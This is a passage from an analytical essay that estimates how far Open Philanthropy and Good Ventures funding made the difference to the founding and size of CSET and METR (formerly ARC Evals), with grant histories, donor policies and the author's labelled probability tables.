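Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and could have had a senior job almost anywhere in his field. He left CSET for the White House in 2021 and became president of the RAND Corporation, a much larger research institute, in 2022. His colleagues included a former CIA officer and a former federal judge. People with such careers don't need a new think tank to work on AI policy, so a refusal from the funder might have ended the plan even if a patient founder could have found the money elsewhere.

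When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in 2019, it said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny, the founder, left. He did leave, and a few months later, in 2021, it granted CSET $38.9 million, so by then it evidently trusted the institution without him. CSET depended on its founder much less in 2021 than in 2019. Open Philanthropy also continued to back Matheny personally. It says it gave RAND $5 million for him to spend as he saw fit.

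In its description of the grant, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication, Open Philanthropy praises the team at length but names no other donor that considered funding CSET. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Neither fact shows whether the idea for CSET began with Matheny or with Open Philanthropy.

#### An estimate

The percentages below are the author's own estimates. If Good Ventures had refused in January 2019, there is perhaps a 60% chance that Matheny would have kept trying to open a center. If he had, there is a 50% chance that another donor would have paid for at least a small one within a year. That makes a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) that CSET would have opened on time. In about a fifth of those cases, someone like Schmidt would have paid for most of the original plan, so the 30% splits into 6% for little change and 24% for a smaller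 center.

If Matheny had kept trying but failed in the first year, he would have had a 40% chance of succeeding later, which adds 12% (0.3 × 0.4). If he had given up, there is a 10% chance that somebody else would have opened a comparable center within five years, which adds 4% (0.4 × 0.1). The chance that CSET is founded later is therefore 16%, and the remaining 54% is the chance that it is never founded.

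On these numbers, it is slightly more likely than not that CSET would never have been founded without Good Ventures. There is a 40% chance that the money only made CSET larger or got it started earlier. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Never founded | Founded later | Founded smaller | Little changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 54% | 16% | 24% | 6% |
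| Another donor had already shown serious interest | 23% | 5% | 58% | 14% |
| Open Philanthropy is absent from the start of planning | 78% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| A program at an existing institute counts as a smaller CSET | 36% | 14% | 44% | 6% |

The row with an interested donor assumes an 80% chance that Matheny would have kept trying and, if he had, a 90% chance that he would have found money within a year. Finding a single letter from 2018 showing interest from Hewlett or Schmidt could therefore cut the estimated chance of "never founded" by more than half. No fact about CSET's budget after 2019 could change that estimate nearly as much.

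Two fair judges with identical documents could reasonably choose differently between the other two rows, because they could imagine Open Philanthropy's absence differently. One might imagine it refusing at the last moment, when Matheny already had a team and a plan. Another might remove it from the earlier conversations too, in which case Matheny might never have made a plan. The table assumes only a 20% chance that he would then have tried.

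The judges could also disagree about what counts as the same organization. If Matheny had gone to RAND in 2019 and built a group there to study AI and security, a judge interested in advice to the government would say that most of CSET had survived, while one interested in Georgetown's center would say that it had never existed. The table is based on the assumption that half the cases in which he gives up would lead to such a program.

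### METR

METR, which tests AI models for danger, also had AI safety donors from the start, but the same steps lead to a very different answer.

METR began as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its first funding therefore appears under ARC's name, and a search for grants to METR would miss it. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* shows that Open Philanthropy granted ARC $1.25 million over two years, following an earlier grant in March 2022. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the total for 2022 at about $1.5 million. Some of that paid for ARC's theoretical research, so METR's share was smaller.

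Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant to ARC may have replaced the FTX money that ARC set aside, since it was for exactly the same amount and came in the month FTX failed. But ARC had other willing supporters, and other donors could have given that much, since SFF alone gave away $16 million in 2022.

METR's later funding depended even less on the dominant donor. METR says its first "institutional-scale" funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative at the conference organization TED that brings several donors together. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced this money in October, for work alongside RAND. METR's current list of supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on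 the list.

The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it whether one of these donors dominates. It also includes pooled funds such as Longview's, whose money could come from any donor. SFF's contribution in 2025 was a modest $548,000, of which $428,000 depended on matching gifts from others.

METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it could make excellent use of about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times that total. If these commitments cover several years, METR's accounts may soon show a spike and drop like Redwood's.

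METR managed this while closing off one of the richest sources of new money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would take gifts from individual employees of AI labs, except senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding. Its present rule is stricter and bars donations made by, or at the direction of, any employee of a frontier AI company. An outsider listing funders who might step in to support METR should therefore leave out Anthropic's newly rich staff. The rule as stated doesn't exclude outside investors in those companies.

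The author estimates that if Good Ventures had refused to fund ARC from early 2022, there is a 10% chance that METR would never have been founded, a 10% chance that it would have been founded later, a 30% chance that it would have started smaller, and a 50% chance that little would have changed. The first figure is low mainly because the sums were small and multiple donors were already interested. The chance that METR would close today without Coefficient Giving is even lower, perhaps 2%, because METR doesn't name it as a donor and has just raised $71 million.

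Evidence that ARC's other supporters had offered only token amounts after FTX failed would raise the first figure considerably, because Open Philanthropy's grant might then have kept the project going. Someone who thinks ARC would have made any cuts to its theoretical research would barely change the figure in response.

METR also depends on access to AI companies' models, which no list of donations includes. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies let it use their models for free, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that no law requires them to let it test models before release. If a foundation stopped funding METR, another could replace it, but no donor could give METR access to an unreleased model.
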